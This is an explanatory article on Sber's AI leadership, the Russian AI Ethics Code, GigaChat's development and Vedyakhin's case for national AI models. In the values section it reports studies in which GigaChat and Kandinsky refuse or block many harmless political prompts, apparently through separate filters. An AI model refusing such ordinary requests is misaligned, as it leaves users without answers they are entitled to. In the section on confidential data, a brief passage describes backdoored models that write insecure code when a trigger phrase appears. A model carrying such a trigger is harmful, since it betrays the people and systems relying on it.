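# Alexander Vedyakhin and the executives who lead AI at Sber

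## How Alexander Vedyakhin came to oversee AI at Sber, 2015–2022

Alexander Vedyakhin is a Russian bank executive who has been First Deputy Chairman of the executive board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, since June 2018. He serves under its chief executive, Herman Gref. Sberbank uses the brand name Sber for itself and its technology businesses, including SberDevices, which helped build the GigaChat language models. Vedyakhin supervises AI units at the bank and speaks for it on AI. He also chairs the supervisory board of AI Alliance Russia, an association of large companies that promotes the technology. He came to this work through banking, particularly credit risk management.

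Sberbank is state-controlled. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, chairs its supervisory board, according to its annual report for 2023 (Sberbank, 2024). The bank serves 110.7 million retail customers and 3.5 million corporate clients, according to *Sberbank reports record 22bln profit in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2026). In the late 2010s it also began to present itself as a technology group. *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (bne IntelliNews, 2019) reported a plan for a "digital ecosystem", a family of online services built around the bank. By April 2021, Sberbank (2021) was showing investors business lines in e-commerce, entertainment, cloud computing, health and education alongside its loans and deposits.

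### From the Volgograd branch to the executive board

Vedyakhin was born in Volgograd in 1977, studied economics at the city's technical university, and joined the local Sberbank branch in 1999 as a senior cashier-controller. He was its deputy manager by the time he left in 2008, according to his profile on the website of the ESG Congress, a sustainability conference. He then spent four years as second-in-command of Sberbank's subsidiary in Ukraine and three years as chief risk officer of DenizBank in Turkey, which Sberbank had bought in 2012.

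In July 2015 he moved to the head office in Moscow as chief risk officer of the whole group and head of its Risk Block ("Block" is Sberbank's word for a top-level division). AI became part of his job because the Risk Block included the bank's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a centre for data research. This work suited a risk division, which has to predict how likely each borrower is to default, and banks were using statistical models to do that long before chatbots. His formal training in AI came in 2018, three years after he took over the laboratory, when he completed a programme in AI and machine learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

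In June 2018 Vedyakhin replaced Maxim Poletaev as First Deputy Chairman. He kept the AI Laboratory and also took charge of a great deal of ordinary banking. His ESG Congress profile lists the units he supervised. The list probably dates from soon after the promotion, because the honours in the same profile stop at 2018 and omit a state order he received in 2021. By about 2022 his responsibilities had shifted, as the table shows.

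| | Soon after June 2018 | About 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and sales | Retail Business; Corporate and Investment Business; Wealth Management (Insurance); Sales Network; Problem Assets | Corporate and Investment Business; Sales Network; International Business; Problem Assets; Partner Financing and Special Projects |
| AI and data | AI Laboratory; Data Science Competence | AI Laboratory; AI and Machine Learning |
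| Other | Control and Coordination; Processes; Control and Expert Group | Environmental and social policy; High-Potential Business Lines; Marketing and Communications |

Two of the ten entries in each column concern AI or data. This is a rough measure of AI's share of his remit, and if anything it is too high, because it counts a small laboratory the same as a division that lends to most of Russia's large companies. More recent summaries of his job begin with services for corporate clients, the sales network and international business. The speakers' list for Sber's *Investor Day 2024* (2024) also includes another executive at his level, First Deputy Chairman Kirill Tsaryov.

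The lists show that the heads of certain AI units worked under Vedyakhin. As their supervising executive, he was responsible for what those units did, but the lists are not evidence that he designed or trained any model himself.

### AI Alliance Russia

His other formal position in AI is outside the bank, in the AI Alliance. Gref announced the Alliance in November 2019 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference. TASS reported from the event that the founders were Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund. Gref named Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as the project's partner in government. The announcement came a few weeks after Russia's national AI strategy to 2030, as East-West Digital News noted in *Russia's AI Alliance launches training programs,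 contests and an investment platform*.

In remarks reproduced on AI Alliance Russia's site, Kirill Bulatov, who headed the Alliance in 2020, said that it took no money from the state and relied on its members' contributions. But the state controlled some of those members, including Sberbank, Gazprom Neft and RDIF. The Alliance works on education, data, investment and regulation, and it collects examples of AI in use for companies to copy. Industrial firms such as the petrochemical group Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal joined later, and by March 2025 it had 17 member companies.

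The supervisory board's best-documented power is approving the director, who runs the Alliance from day to day. In March 2025 the board used this power to appoint Valeria Vorobyova, who until then had headed a department at the Ministry of Economic Development, where she oversaw the federal AI project. AI Alliance Russia's notice, *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025), calls Vedyakhin chairman of the supervisory board, so he held the post by then.

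It is harder to say when he became chairman of the Alliance's board. The Alliance gave only his Sberbank title when it reported the adoption of its ethics code in October 2021, and again on its home page in April 2024, *Список компаний* ("List of companies", 2024). These omissions are weak evidence that he became chairman between April 2024 and March 2025, because the Alliance sometimes leaves the title out even now. Its July 2026 article *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), on his interview with a Chinese technology outlet, gives only the bank post, although he was certainly chairman by then. He may have chaired the board for years before 2025. The Alliance's announcements mention no other Alliance post for him. Bulatov and Vorobyova held the executive job, and his Sberbank colleague Andrey Neznamov leads the commission that looks after the ethics code.

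### The 2021 AI Code of Ethics

That code was the Alliance's first large piece of work on regulation. The six member companies signed it on 26 October 2021, together with other firms and research organisations, at a forum in front of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff of the presidential administration. HSE University, whose experts took part in the drafting, lists the Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development as the main participants. Sberbank was one of only three companies on the Russian market that already had such rules of their own, according to Kommersant (2021).

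AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) covers only civilian uses of AI, and only the ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations leave open. Its central rule is that signatories may not hand moral choices to an AI system or treat it as answerable for its own decisions, and that a person or legal entity must always bear the consequences. Human supervision should match each system's purpose, and people should be able to cancel a machine's decision "where reasonably applicable". For critical applications, the code encourages a risk assessment by a neutral outsider "in special cases", provided that it does not harm the system's performance or expose trade secrets.

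Other clauses are narrower than their headings suggest. The non-discrimination clause covers algorithms that *intentionally* discriminate, and it exempts rules that treat groups of users differently if the company openly declares them. This matters a good deal for a bank, because much of a lending model's function is to score customers by group, and most researchers worry mainly about unintended harm. The code also encourages companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine when their rights are at stake. The commission has since advised against requiring this in every case, saying that disclosure is sometimes unjustified or that people can already tell.

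Under a provision on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that make themselves more capable, signatories are to cooperate in identifying how anyone might create "strong" or universal AI and in preventing the threats it may carry. The use of such systems "should be under the control of the state". The drafters did not define the term or say which state body would exercise this control.

Signing the code is voluntary. Organisations that sign agree to follow its recommendations, but the text contains no penalty for ignoring them. There is a small incentive to sign, because membership "may be taken into account" when support measures are granted. On its current site, *AI Ethics Code*, the Alliance describes the document as having a "nonbinding nature".

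Each signatory is supposed to appoint an ethics officer, preferably on joining or within two months. Representatives of the signatories elect a commission, and the Alliance provides its secretariat. The commission keeps the register of members, issues recommendations through working groups and takes questions and complaints from the public. In July 2024 the representatives re-elected Neznamov as its chairman, as the Alliance reported in *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI* (2024). He is a managing director at Sberbank, where he heads the Center for Human-Centered AI. Yandex, universities and lawyers' bodies also have seats on the commission. Neznamov also sits on a working group assigned to assess whether signatories comply.

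Membership grew slowly at first. RUSSOFT, in *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics*, reported that at least a hundred companies were expected to join by the end of 2021. About 30 organisations had joined by mid-November of that year, and 113 a year later, by Chernyshenko's count in AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The total was just over 380 in July 2024. Then 423 organisations signed at a single technology congress, which accounts for most of the rise to more than 850 by March 2025. The register now holds 1,294 names. The Alliance also adapted the text for foreigners. The later English edition, *AI Ethics Code* (2023), replaces references to the legislation of the Russian Federation with references to "national legislation". The membership figures are little evidence of how members behave, and the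 mass signings make it hard to believe that anyone examined each new member's practices.

### How much of this was Vedyakhin's work

The strongest claim for Vedyakhin's personal role comes from Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko, whom the newspaper Kommersant quoted in its birthdays column on 19 February 2022, the day before Vedyakhin turned 45. Chernyshenko credited Vedyakhin's active participation for the ethics code, the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" (the government's AI support programme) and Sberbank's standing as the federal centre of competence in AI.

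Chernyshenko was the minister who attended the signing, so he was in a position to know, but a birthday tribute is not a reliable guide to who deserves credit. The other evidence mostly concerns the bank. HSE University's account of the drafting names institutions and does not mention Vedyakhin. At the signing, he said that Sberbank "had considerably contributed", but did not claim credit for any part of the text himself. On the federal project, a government document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows Sberbank's own AI measures and the project's results feeding into one national roadmap, which the Ministry of Economic Development coordinates. The closest to independent evidence about Vedyakhin himself is a September 2021 government decision that put him on a working group for AI research centres.

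Most likely, Vedyakhin was the code's senior sponsor at its most influential corporate backer, and lawyers and policy specialists wrote it. Chernyshenko's words are compatible with this, and no outside account credits him with a larger role.

### The case against a voluntary code

Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia for their peer-reviewed article *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They found that Russia's approach relies on unenforceable ethical principles and was strongly influenced by the big technology companies. They call it a "regulatory gift" from the state to the industry. According to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), the government lifted regulatory barriers to shield the local technology sector from sanctions, believing that the public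 would benefit from putting domestic innovation ahead of consumer protection. This approach risks ethics washing, in which companies advertise their principles without changing what they do.

On their account, the government meant well and the harm to the public interest would be unintended. The structure of the code still supports their argument. Sberbank helped to draft it and was among the first to sign, and one of the bank's managing directors chairs the commission that follows up on it. *Траектории развития дискуссий об этике в области искусственного интеллекта* ("Trajectories of the debate on AI ethics"), from the AI centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, similarly describes developers as wanting an approach centred on people but without rigid limits on the technology. The centre's director is a member of the commission, so the centre is unlikely to be hostile to the code.

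The code's defenders reply mainly that self-regulation speeds development. At the commission's meeting in July 2024, speakers argued that it had let Russian AI develop faster than the industry does in countries with strict rules, though the Alliance's report of the meeting gives no comparison to support this. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia*, add that governments elsewhere are also wary of a single law for all AI and prefer more flexible arrangements. I think a better reply would start with the role of ethics alongside law.

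Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021) made that case the year the code was adopted. They proposed using ethics together with legislation and technical standards, and expected the combination to raise trust in AI. On that view, a code without penalties is acceptable because binding law covers the serious cases. The strength of this argument depends on whether such law exists, and in 2021 the drafters were writing for the questions that Russian law had left open. The voluntary model has kept its appeal. In July 2025 the Bank of Russia, which regulates Sberbank and could have issued requirements, presented its own voluntary AI code for the financial market, as Vladimir Kuznetsov (2025) reported.

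### The sanctions of 2022

Western governments imposed sanctions on Sberbank soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the bank had to leave its European markets. Several governments also sanctioned its executives personally. The United States listed Vedyakhin on 24 February, the day the invasion began. Britain followed on 24 March with an asset freeze and a travel ban, according to Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions*, a Latvian database. Canada, Australia and New Zealand took similar steps that spring. The European Union, Switzerland and Japan have also sanctioned him, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's entry *VEDYAKHIN Aleksandr Aleksandrovich*. The British entry identifies him as First Deputy Chairman of Sberbank's executive board, the post he still holds.

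## Who built and presented GigaChat, 2019–2026

GigaChat is both a chatbot and the family of language models behind it. Sber first released it for testing in April 2023. SberDevices, which did much of the building, began by making voice assistants and smart devices for the bank. Konstantin Kruglov was its chief executive then.

### Konstantin Kruglov and the voice assistants

Kruglov had worked on Yandex's smart speaker before he joined Sberbank in 2019. He had also worked in finance, at the investment bank Troika Dialog, Deutsche Bank and the online bank Tinkoff, according to emergingmarkets.me's *sberbank promotes tech unit chief to senior vp*. SberDevices was then a department of the bank's technology division. When Sberbank promoted him to senior vice-president, he stayed in that division and kept charge of speech, natural language processing, virtual assistants, and software that recognises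 customers by face or voice.

The evidence does not support crediting Kruglov with GigaChat, although a chatbot needs several of these technologies. It is unclear when he left SberDevices, but it was no later than July 2024, when UzDaily's *TBC Uzbekistan appoints Konstantin Kruglov as Head of AI* (2024) reported his new job. He was to lead AI strategy at TBC Uzbekistan, a digital bank with 15 million registered users, as FF News' *TBC Uzbekistan Appoints Konstantin Kruglov as Head of AI* also reported. GigaChat had come out 15 months before that, so he may have left SberDevices before or after the launch. His name is missing from the detailed credits that GigaChat's developers published in 2025. He may have hired some of the people who later built the model, but that is a guess.

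### Departures and a sale in 2022

David Rafalovsky, who had run Sberbank's Technology Block since August 2018, left in the first days of the war in Ukraine, according to the news outlet RBC. ICT.Moscow's *Head of the Sberbank's IT Department David Rafalovsky Leaves the Company* (2022) relayed RBC's report on 28 February 2022. The bank did not comment. Sberbank built its Christofari supercomputer during his tenure, and three months before the report he had announced a research centre in Berlin to attract machine learning specialists.

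Alexey Poddubny, a vice-president, took over as acting head. ICT.Moscow reported that his duties included the SberDevices assistants, the SberCloud business and the supercomputer. SberDevices therefore still answered to the bank's technology chief at that point.

Sber later sold a group of its digital businesses to a company called New Opportunities. In a September 2024 announcement of new office equipment, the bank's press service called SberDevices "a Sber partner", which suggests that the bank no longer owned it directly. The change probably happened in the 2022 sale, though a product announcement is weak evidence of a change of owner. SberDevices also took a second name, SaluteDevices, after its Salute voice assistants. GigaChat's researchers sign their work with the new name, while Sber kept using the old one for hardware.

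The change of status makes it harder to tell who is responsible for GigaChat. Sber puts its brand on the model and its executives launch each version, but some of the engineers may work for a company the bank does not formally own.

### The launch in April 2023

The first version of GigaChat was open only to invited testers. Its two main parts were NeONKA, which handled text, and Kandinsky 2.1, an existing Sber model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Users could ask for an image in the same conversation as an essay or code. Three teams contributed: SberDevices, Sber AI (the bank's own AI developers) and AIRI, a Moscow AI research institute.

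Herman Gref was the public spokesman for the launch of the first GigaChat, as he had been for Sber's large AI announcements since 2019. The best-known person associated with that first version therefore had no technical part in it.

### Fedor Minkin's team

*GigaChat Family*, the GigaChat team's June 2025 paper, is the best record of who did the technical work. It lists 33 contributors by task. It credits Fedor Minkin with administration and supervision and gives his address for correspondence. Gregory Leleytner, Evgenii Kosarev and Valentin Mamedov trained the base model, and five others prepared its data. The largest group, 15 people, prepared the examples used to train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Alena Fenogenova coordinated the research and worked on the tests.

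No member of Sberbank's executive board appears among the contributors. The team separately thanks two senior figures: Sergey Markov, with his research and development colleagues, for early feedback and contributions, and Andrey Belevtsev for "visionary insights and strategic guidance". The wording suggests that Markov was close to the technical work at the start and that Belevtsev acted as a sponsor.

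The models in the paper use a *mixture of experts*, a design that reduces the computation needed to run a large model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through one big block of calculations in each layer. The GigaChat team replaced that block with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token. Two further experts process every token, so that the other 64 do not all have to learn the same basics. The layer then combines the results and passes them to the next layer, which has its own router. The first of the 28 layers keeps an ordinary block because the team had trouble distributing tokens among experts there.

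The resulting model, GigaChat-A3B, has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for any one token. This reduces computation, though a computer running the model still has to hold all 20 billion in memory. In the team's experiments, it trained twice as fast as dense models of a comparable class, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and took 40% less time to respond.

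The team describes GigaChat as made specifically for Russian, but nearly 64% of the filtered web text used in training was English and about 26% was Russian. The developers did adapt the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, to Russian. They produced more than a hundred candidates and chose the one that performed best, with Russian as the main language. A tokenizer that cuts Russian words into fewer pieces lets the model fit more Russian text into the same number of tokens.

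After the main training, the team taught the model to chat, using about 250,000 examples, and then trained one version on pairs of better and worse answers. The usual method for this rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between the good answer and the bad one. A model can do this just by making the bad answer less likely, which the team linked to invented facts and unstable behaviour. The team therefore weighted the two answers separately and added a reward for making the good answer more likely. The benefit was modest. A score for recognising helpful answers rose from 0.78 to 0.83, but the overall result in Russian did not improve and the score on hard mathematics problems fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

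On MERA, a set of tests in Russian, the small open model scored 0.512. GigaChat 2 MAX, a closed model and the strongest in the family at the time, scored 0.670. That was above OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.642) and slightly below DeepSeek V3 (0.677) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.682). People scored 0.852. On one standard coding test, the small open model solved 33% of the problems, while Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of similar class, solved 85%.

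MERA is not neutral, because Fenogenova and Markov helped create it and the AI Alliance hosts its leaderboard. Still, its creators did not arrange for GigaChat to win, since a foreign model came first in their own comparison.

### The managers above the engineers

Several executives have ranked between this team and the top of the bank. Denis Filippov headed SberDevices after Kruglov, and Belevtsev was a senior vice-president responsible for technological development. In May 2024 Sberbank hired Kirill Menshov as senior vice-president and head of the Technology Block. He had been senior vice-president for IT at Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, since 2017, according to Interfax's *Rostelecom senior VP Menshov to move to similar position at Sberbank* (2024). Menshov took over the post that Rafalovsky had left two years before. GigaChat had already been public for a year by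 then, so he cannot have founded it.

In October 2025 the bank moved generative AI from the existing structure into a separate unit under Anton Frolov. According to Interfax's *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI* (2025), he developed Yandex's translation service and search engine, rose from technology chief to chief executive of the content platform Zen, moved to VK when it bought Zen in 2022, and became VK's chief technology officer in 2025. At Sberbank he is responsible for the "technological foundation" of generative AI, meaning the platforms and models. Frolov therefore has the clearest formal responsibility for GigaChat today of all the senior managers covered here.

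The bank did not say in its announcement whom Frolov would report to. He may report to Vedyakhin, who supervised the AI Laboratory and a machine learning unit around 2022, but that was three years before the new unit existed. Because the bank calls the area a priority, Frolov could equally well report directly to Gref.

Sber published a preview of the large GigaChat 3 Ultra less than a month after announcing his appointment. Training a model of that size takes far longer, so the credit must go mainly to people who were there before him. GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 both came out in 2026, during his time there.

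Vedyakhin's visible role in GigaChat has been to talk about it publicly. He told Reuters in advance about a version that could reason, working through intermediate steps before answering. In the June 2025 paper, the developers had listed the lack of advanced reasoning as a limitation and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of what theirs could not do. By GigaChat 3.5, Sber had a separate reasoning model. Vedyakhin's preview shows that he knew the development plan and had the authority to discuss it, as one would expect of a First Deputy Chairman, but it does not show that he built the model.

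### Exams as publicity

Sber has also promoted GigaChat through exam results. In 2023 the model scored 67 out of 100 in social studies on the Unified State Exam, the school-leaving test that Russian universities use for admissions. The average score that year was 56.4.

A state institute writes this exam, and trained examiners mark pupils' longer written answers. A chatbot cannot enter as a candidate, so GigaChat's 67 points are not an official mark. Their value as evidence depends largely on who marked the written part and whether they knew that a machine had produced it, neither of which can be known from the score. The comparison with the average is also weaker than it looks, because textbooks, past papers and model answers are all over the internet, and the model may have absorbed many of them. The result is reasonable evidence that the 2023 GigaChat could write acceptable school-level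 answers in Russian, but poor evidence that it understood society better than the average school-leaver.

In March 2026 GigaChat answered 500 questions at Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow, and scored 76.9%. With that many questions, chance would move the score by up to about four percentage points either way, so the result is fairly stable. But 76.9% of 500 is 384.5, so the graders must have given partial credit, weighted the questions or averaged several attempts, and each of these can change a score noticeably. Holding the test at a university gives it some credibility. The result would be more convincing if outsiders had written the questions, kept them secret beforehand and also tested rival models on them.

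The MERA tests come closer to that last condition because they include a task based on the Unified State Exam and give every model the same questions. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.581 on this task, compared with 0.536 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.457 for GPT-4o and 0.701 for people. GigaChat was ahead of both foreign models but well behind humans, the reverse of what the 2023 result suggested.

### What Sber trained and what it borrowed

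Sber's claim that it built GigaChat itself depends on the difference between a model's architecture and its weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what each one calculates, and how the parts connect. Companies often publish their architectures, and others may use them. The weights are the parameter values produced by training, which takes most of the computing. Training "from scratch" means starting from random values rather than from weights someone else has trained.

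GigaChat's architecture has borrowed a good deal from the Chinese company DeepSeek since the first open model. The developers acknowledge in their paper that they followed DeepSeek's ideas about experts. The files of *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published under its ai-sage account, include code with DeepSeek's name in the titles. This shows that the team reused DeepSeek's design and software, but it is not evidence that they borrowed its weights.

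GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, released in November 2025, followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. It has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion per token. Its developers describe it on the ai-sage page as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on their own collection of texts, and Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025) repeated the claim about its training. Besides the mixture of experts, the model uses two techniques from DeepSeek V3. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the data that a model stores about earlier text. Multi-token prediction lets the model predict several tokens at once, which the developers say makes it about 40% faster.

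The preview scored lower than the older GigaChat 2 MAX in four tests of chat answer quality, averaging 43.6 points against 59.1. The next version, 3.1 Ultra, kept the architecture and reached 81.6 after the team improved its data and added the training on better and worse answers that the preview had lacked. These figures come from the developers' own description of the model on Hugging Face, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. The developers also put the whole family's use of synthetic text, which other models generate, at about 5.5 trillion tokens.

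Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026) reported that Sber made GigaChat 3.5 Ultra free to users and open to developers on 6 July 2026. With this model, the engineers moved further from DeepSeek's design. It has 432 billion parameters and uses 28 billion at a time. Some of its layers keep DeepSeek's form of attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text. The others use Gated DeltaNet, another published technique, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The combination needs about a quarter as much memory per token as GigaChat 3.1. On the model's card, Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the developers call this a "self-designed hybrid architecture", which is fair if it refers to how they combined the parts. The model averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which is considerably larger.

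The cards for 3.1 and 3.5 do not repeat the words "from scratch". For 3.5, there is other evidence that Sber trained the model itself. It published the base model and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Outsiders can examine these, which makes it harder to pass off another company's model as one's own.

GigaChat 4 followed at the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. Its main new ability is to plan and carry out long tasks with other software. Sberbank's representatives told CNews, in *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), that the world's leading models could already do this and that a Russian one now could too. For each token, the model chooses 8 of 256 experts, plus one that is always active. It can take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as 3.5. Antipov (2026) reported in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его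 может любой* that Sber raised its planned training text from about 11 to 20 trillion tokens. Faisal (2026) reported in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that 48 of the model's attention layers use Gated DeltaNet and 16 use a newer DeepSeek method that picks out only the most relevant earlier passages.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Main borrowed elements | Evidence that Sber trained it |
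|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B (paper of June 2025) | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | DeepSeek's expert design and code | Developers state "from scratch" |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (November 2025) | 702 billion | 36 billion | DeepSeek V3's experts, attention and multi-token prediction | Developers state "from scratch" |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | 432 billion | 28 billion | DeepSeek's attention; Gated DeltaNet | Published base model and checkpoints |
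| GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | 708 billion | 41 billion | DeepSeek Sparse Attention; Gated DeltaNet | Published base model and checkpoints |

GigaChat 4 is much better at programming than GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, though how much better depends on which score is used for the older model. GigaChat 4 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software faults. The developers now give 64.7% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, but the July card lists 42.6%. The higher figure may come from the separate reasoning version of 3.5 or from a different test set-up.

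GigaChat 4's standing among competitors varies by task. ITWeb's promotional release for Sber, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), ranks it first in Russian conversation with 86 points, ahead of Qwen 3.5 with 82. It also beat DeepSeek 4.1 on command-line tasks, 71.3% to 61.8%. But it scored 23.9% on difficult academic questions, compared with 43.4% for DeepSeek 4.1, and lost to a DeepSeek model in a test of longer software projects, 35.4% to 74.3%. Faisal points out that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

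Anyone may use the full model commercially, but running even its compact form takes 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and Sber itself has difficulty obtaining such chips. A smaller GigaChat 4, with 37 billion parameters, runs on a single H100. Its licence allows individuals to use it for research and hobbies but prohibits commercial use.

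## Vedyakhin's case for national AI models, 2024–2026

Vedyakhin argues that Russia cannot be a sovereign country without its own language models. He has made this case mainly in interviews and at business forums, adding new reasons over two years. Sber has a commercial interest in the argument, because the bank would be one of the main suppliers if the Russian state used only Russian models.

### From a salad to a "nuclear club"

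In a December 2024 Reuters interview, carried in Inside Telecom's *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions*, Vedyakhin said that any country that considers itself independent should have its own large language model. Russia then ranked 31st of 83 countries, well behind Brazil and India, in the Global AI Index, which the British company Tortoise Media compiles from measures of AI use, innovation and investment. Vedyakhin expected its position to improve greatly by 2030, and said Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China "on a range of parameters".

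Vedyakhin's example of what foreign models get wrong was "herring under a fur coat", a popular Russian salad. He said a typical Western model would draw a fish wearing a fur coat.

At the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok in September 2025, Vedyakhin said that ChatGPT was a good model but that its values were "different from traditional ones". According to TASS's *Country cannot achieve sovereignty without its own AI model*, he wanted a national model to understand the country's dialects and culture as well as its language, and thought no global model did.

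Two months later, in an interview reported in Bryanski's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*, Vedyakhin said that a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own national language models was forming. He said Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI, and that it needed at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for public services, healthcare and education. He also said it was "simply prohibited" to put confidential information into a foreign model.

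In July 2026, at the WAIC conference in China, the Chinese outlet SINA asked Vedyakhin what would happen if China restricted access to its most advanced models. He replied that this possibility confirmed Russia's strategy, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). He said the companies in the Alliance had built their models as a "sovereign stack", meaning that they also controlled the computers and employed the engineers.

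He has therefore given three reasons for national models: confidentiality, values and security of supply. They support rather different policies.

### Confidential data

When an official types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to computers that an American company controls, so a government has good reason to keep medical or tax records out of it. But an open-weight model is a set of files that a ministry can download and run in its own data centre, without an internet connection if necessary. The records then stay in the building wherever the developer trained the model, so confidentiality is a good argument for Russian servers but does not require a Russian model.

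A developer could train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, for instance by writing insecure code, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule this out. The danger grows when the model can act through other software. This would be a stronger security reason to keep foreign models out of state systems than the one Vedyakhin gave Reuters, though testing and restricted permissions would also reduce the risk.

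### Values and knowledge of Russia

Some evidence suggests that models reflect the politics of the country they come from. iva, a user of the forum LessWrong, put 21 politically sensitive questions about China to Qwen, a Chinese model, and reported the results in *iva's shortform*. Nineteen of the answers favoured the Communist Party's position, in both English and Chinese. It was a quick test, and another AI model judged the answers.

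The values of a foreign model are not fixed, however. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had three American models rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and found that the same model could assess the war differently depending on the language. Instructions can also change a model's answers. In the tests for *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GigaChat-Max sided with China in every dispute with Britain when told in Russian to answer as a Chinese patriot. The American model Llama 4 Maverick did so in about nine cases out of ten. Whoever runs a model can apparently change much of its political output.

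Knowledge of Russian culture is an even weaker reason to train a model from scratch, because further training on Russian texts and pictures can teach a foreign model what the salad looks like. GigaChat's advantage in Russian also seems small, since its overall scores in the language are close to those of its foreign rivals. A model built in Moscow also learns much from foreign writers, because so much of its training text is in English.

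The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that GigaChat MAX had "lackluster Russian language capabilities". It gave the model's size as 20 billion parameters, which matches the small open GigaChat model, so the newspaper may have attributed the small model's weaknesses to the large one.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), from Ghent University in Belgium, is the best study of how GigaChat handles politics. It analysed what 14 models wrote about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Across all the models, 3.3% of more than 156,000 answers were refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Many of the refusals repeated the same wording, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer with a prepared message. Some other refusals may mean only that a model did not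 recognise the person.

Iva asked the open-weight GigaChat 3 preview 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. The model refused two in English and three in Russian, and only three of its Russian answers had a pro-Russian bias. The two tests used different versions and different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, they are consistent with the idea that much of the censorship happens in Sber's chat service and that the model itself is fairly uncensored. If so, Sber could put the same filter around a foreign model, which makes the values argument for training a Russian one much weaker.

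Filters of this kind are also crude. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, with its American rival Midjourney and found that Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts about the war, while Midjourney blocked none. Some of the blocked prompts used the Kremlin's own language and asked for pictures of cities "liberated" by Russia. This looks more like avoiding a dangerous subject than promoting national values.

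President Vladimir Putin wants Russian models to promote Russian values. At the AI Journey conference in November 2026, he said that the models must learn from these values because otherwise AI would suggest foreign ones to millions of people, Kommersant reported. He called this a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking". His aim goes well beyond Vedyakhin's salad example, and it is political, so benchmark scores can't determine whether it is right. Users may not share it. Meduza's *certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025) noted that Russians reportedly preferred foreign chatbots.

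Noels and colleagues partly support Vedyakhin. They recommend investment in "indigenous AI systems" so that people can choose among models with different outlooks. But they want this paired with openness about what each model refuses to discuss, and GigaChat did badly on that openness.

### Access to foreign models

The supply argument is the strongest of the three. A foreign company can close a hosted service to Russian users overnight. It cannot take back weights that Russians have already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version, and an old model loses its value within a year or two. A country can continue by itself if it has kept a team able to train large models. If it has only adapted other people's models, it would have to learn to train its own after the supply had stopped.

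This argument supports maintaining the ability to train models, but it does not show that every hospital and school should use a Russian model while better foreign ones are available. Vedyakhin thinks a complete break with China is unlikely and expects access to become "more regulated". Putin sounded more worried in November when, according to Vedomosti's summary, he warned that Russia must not end up in a position where others cut it off from AI technology.

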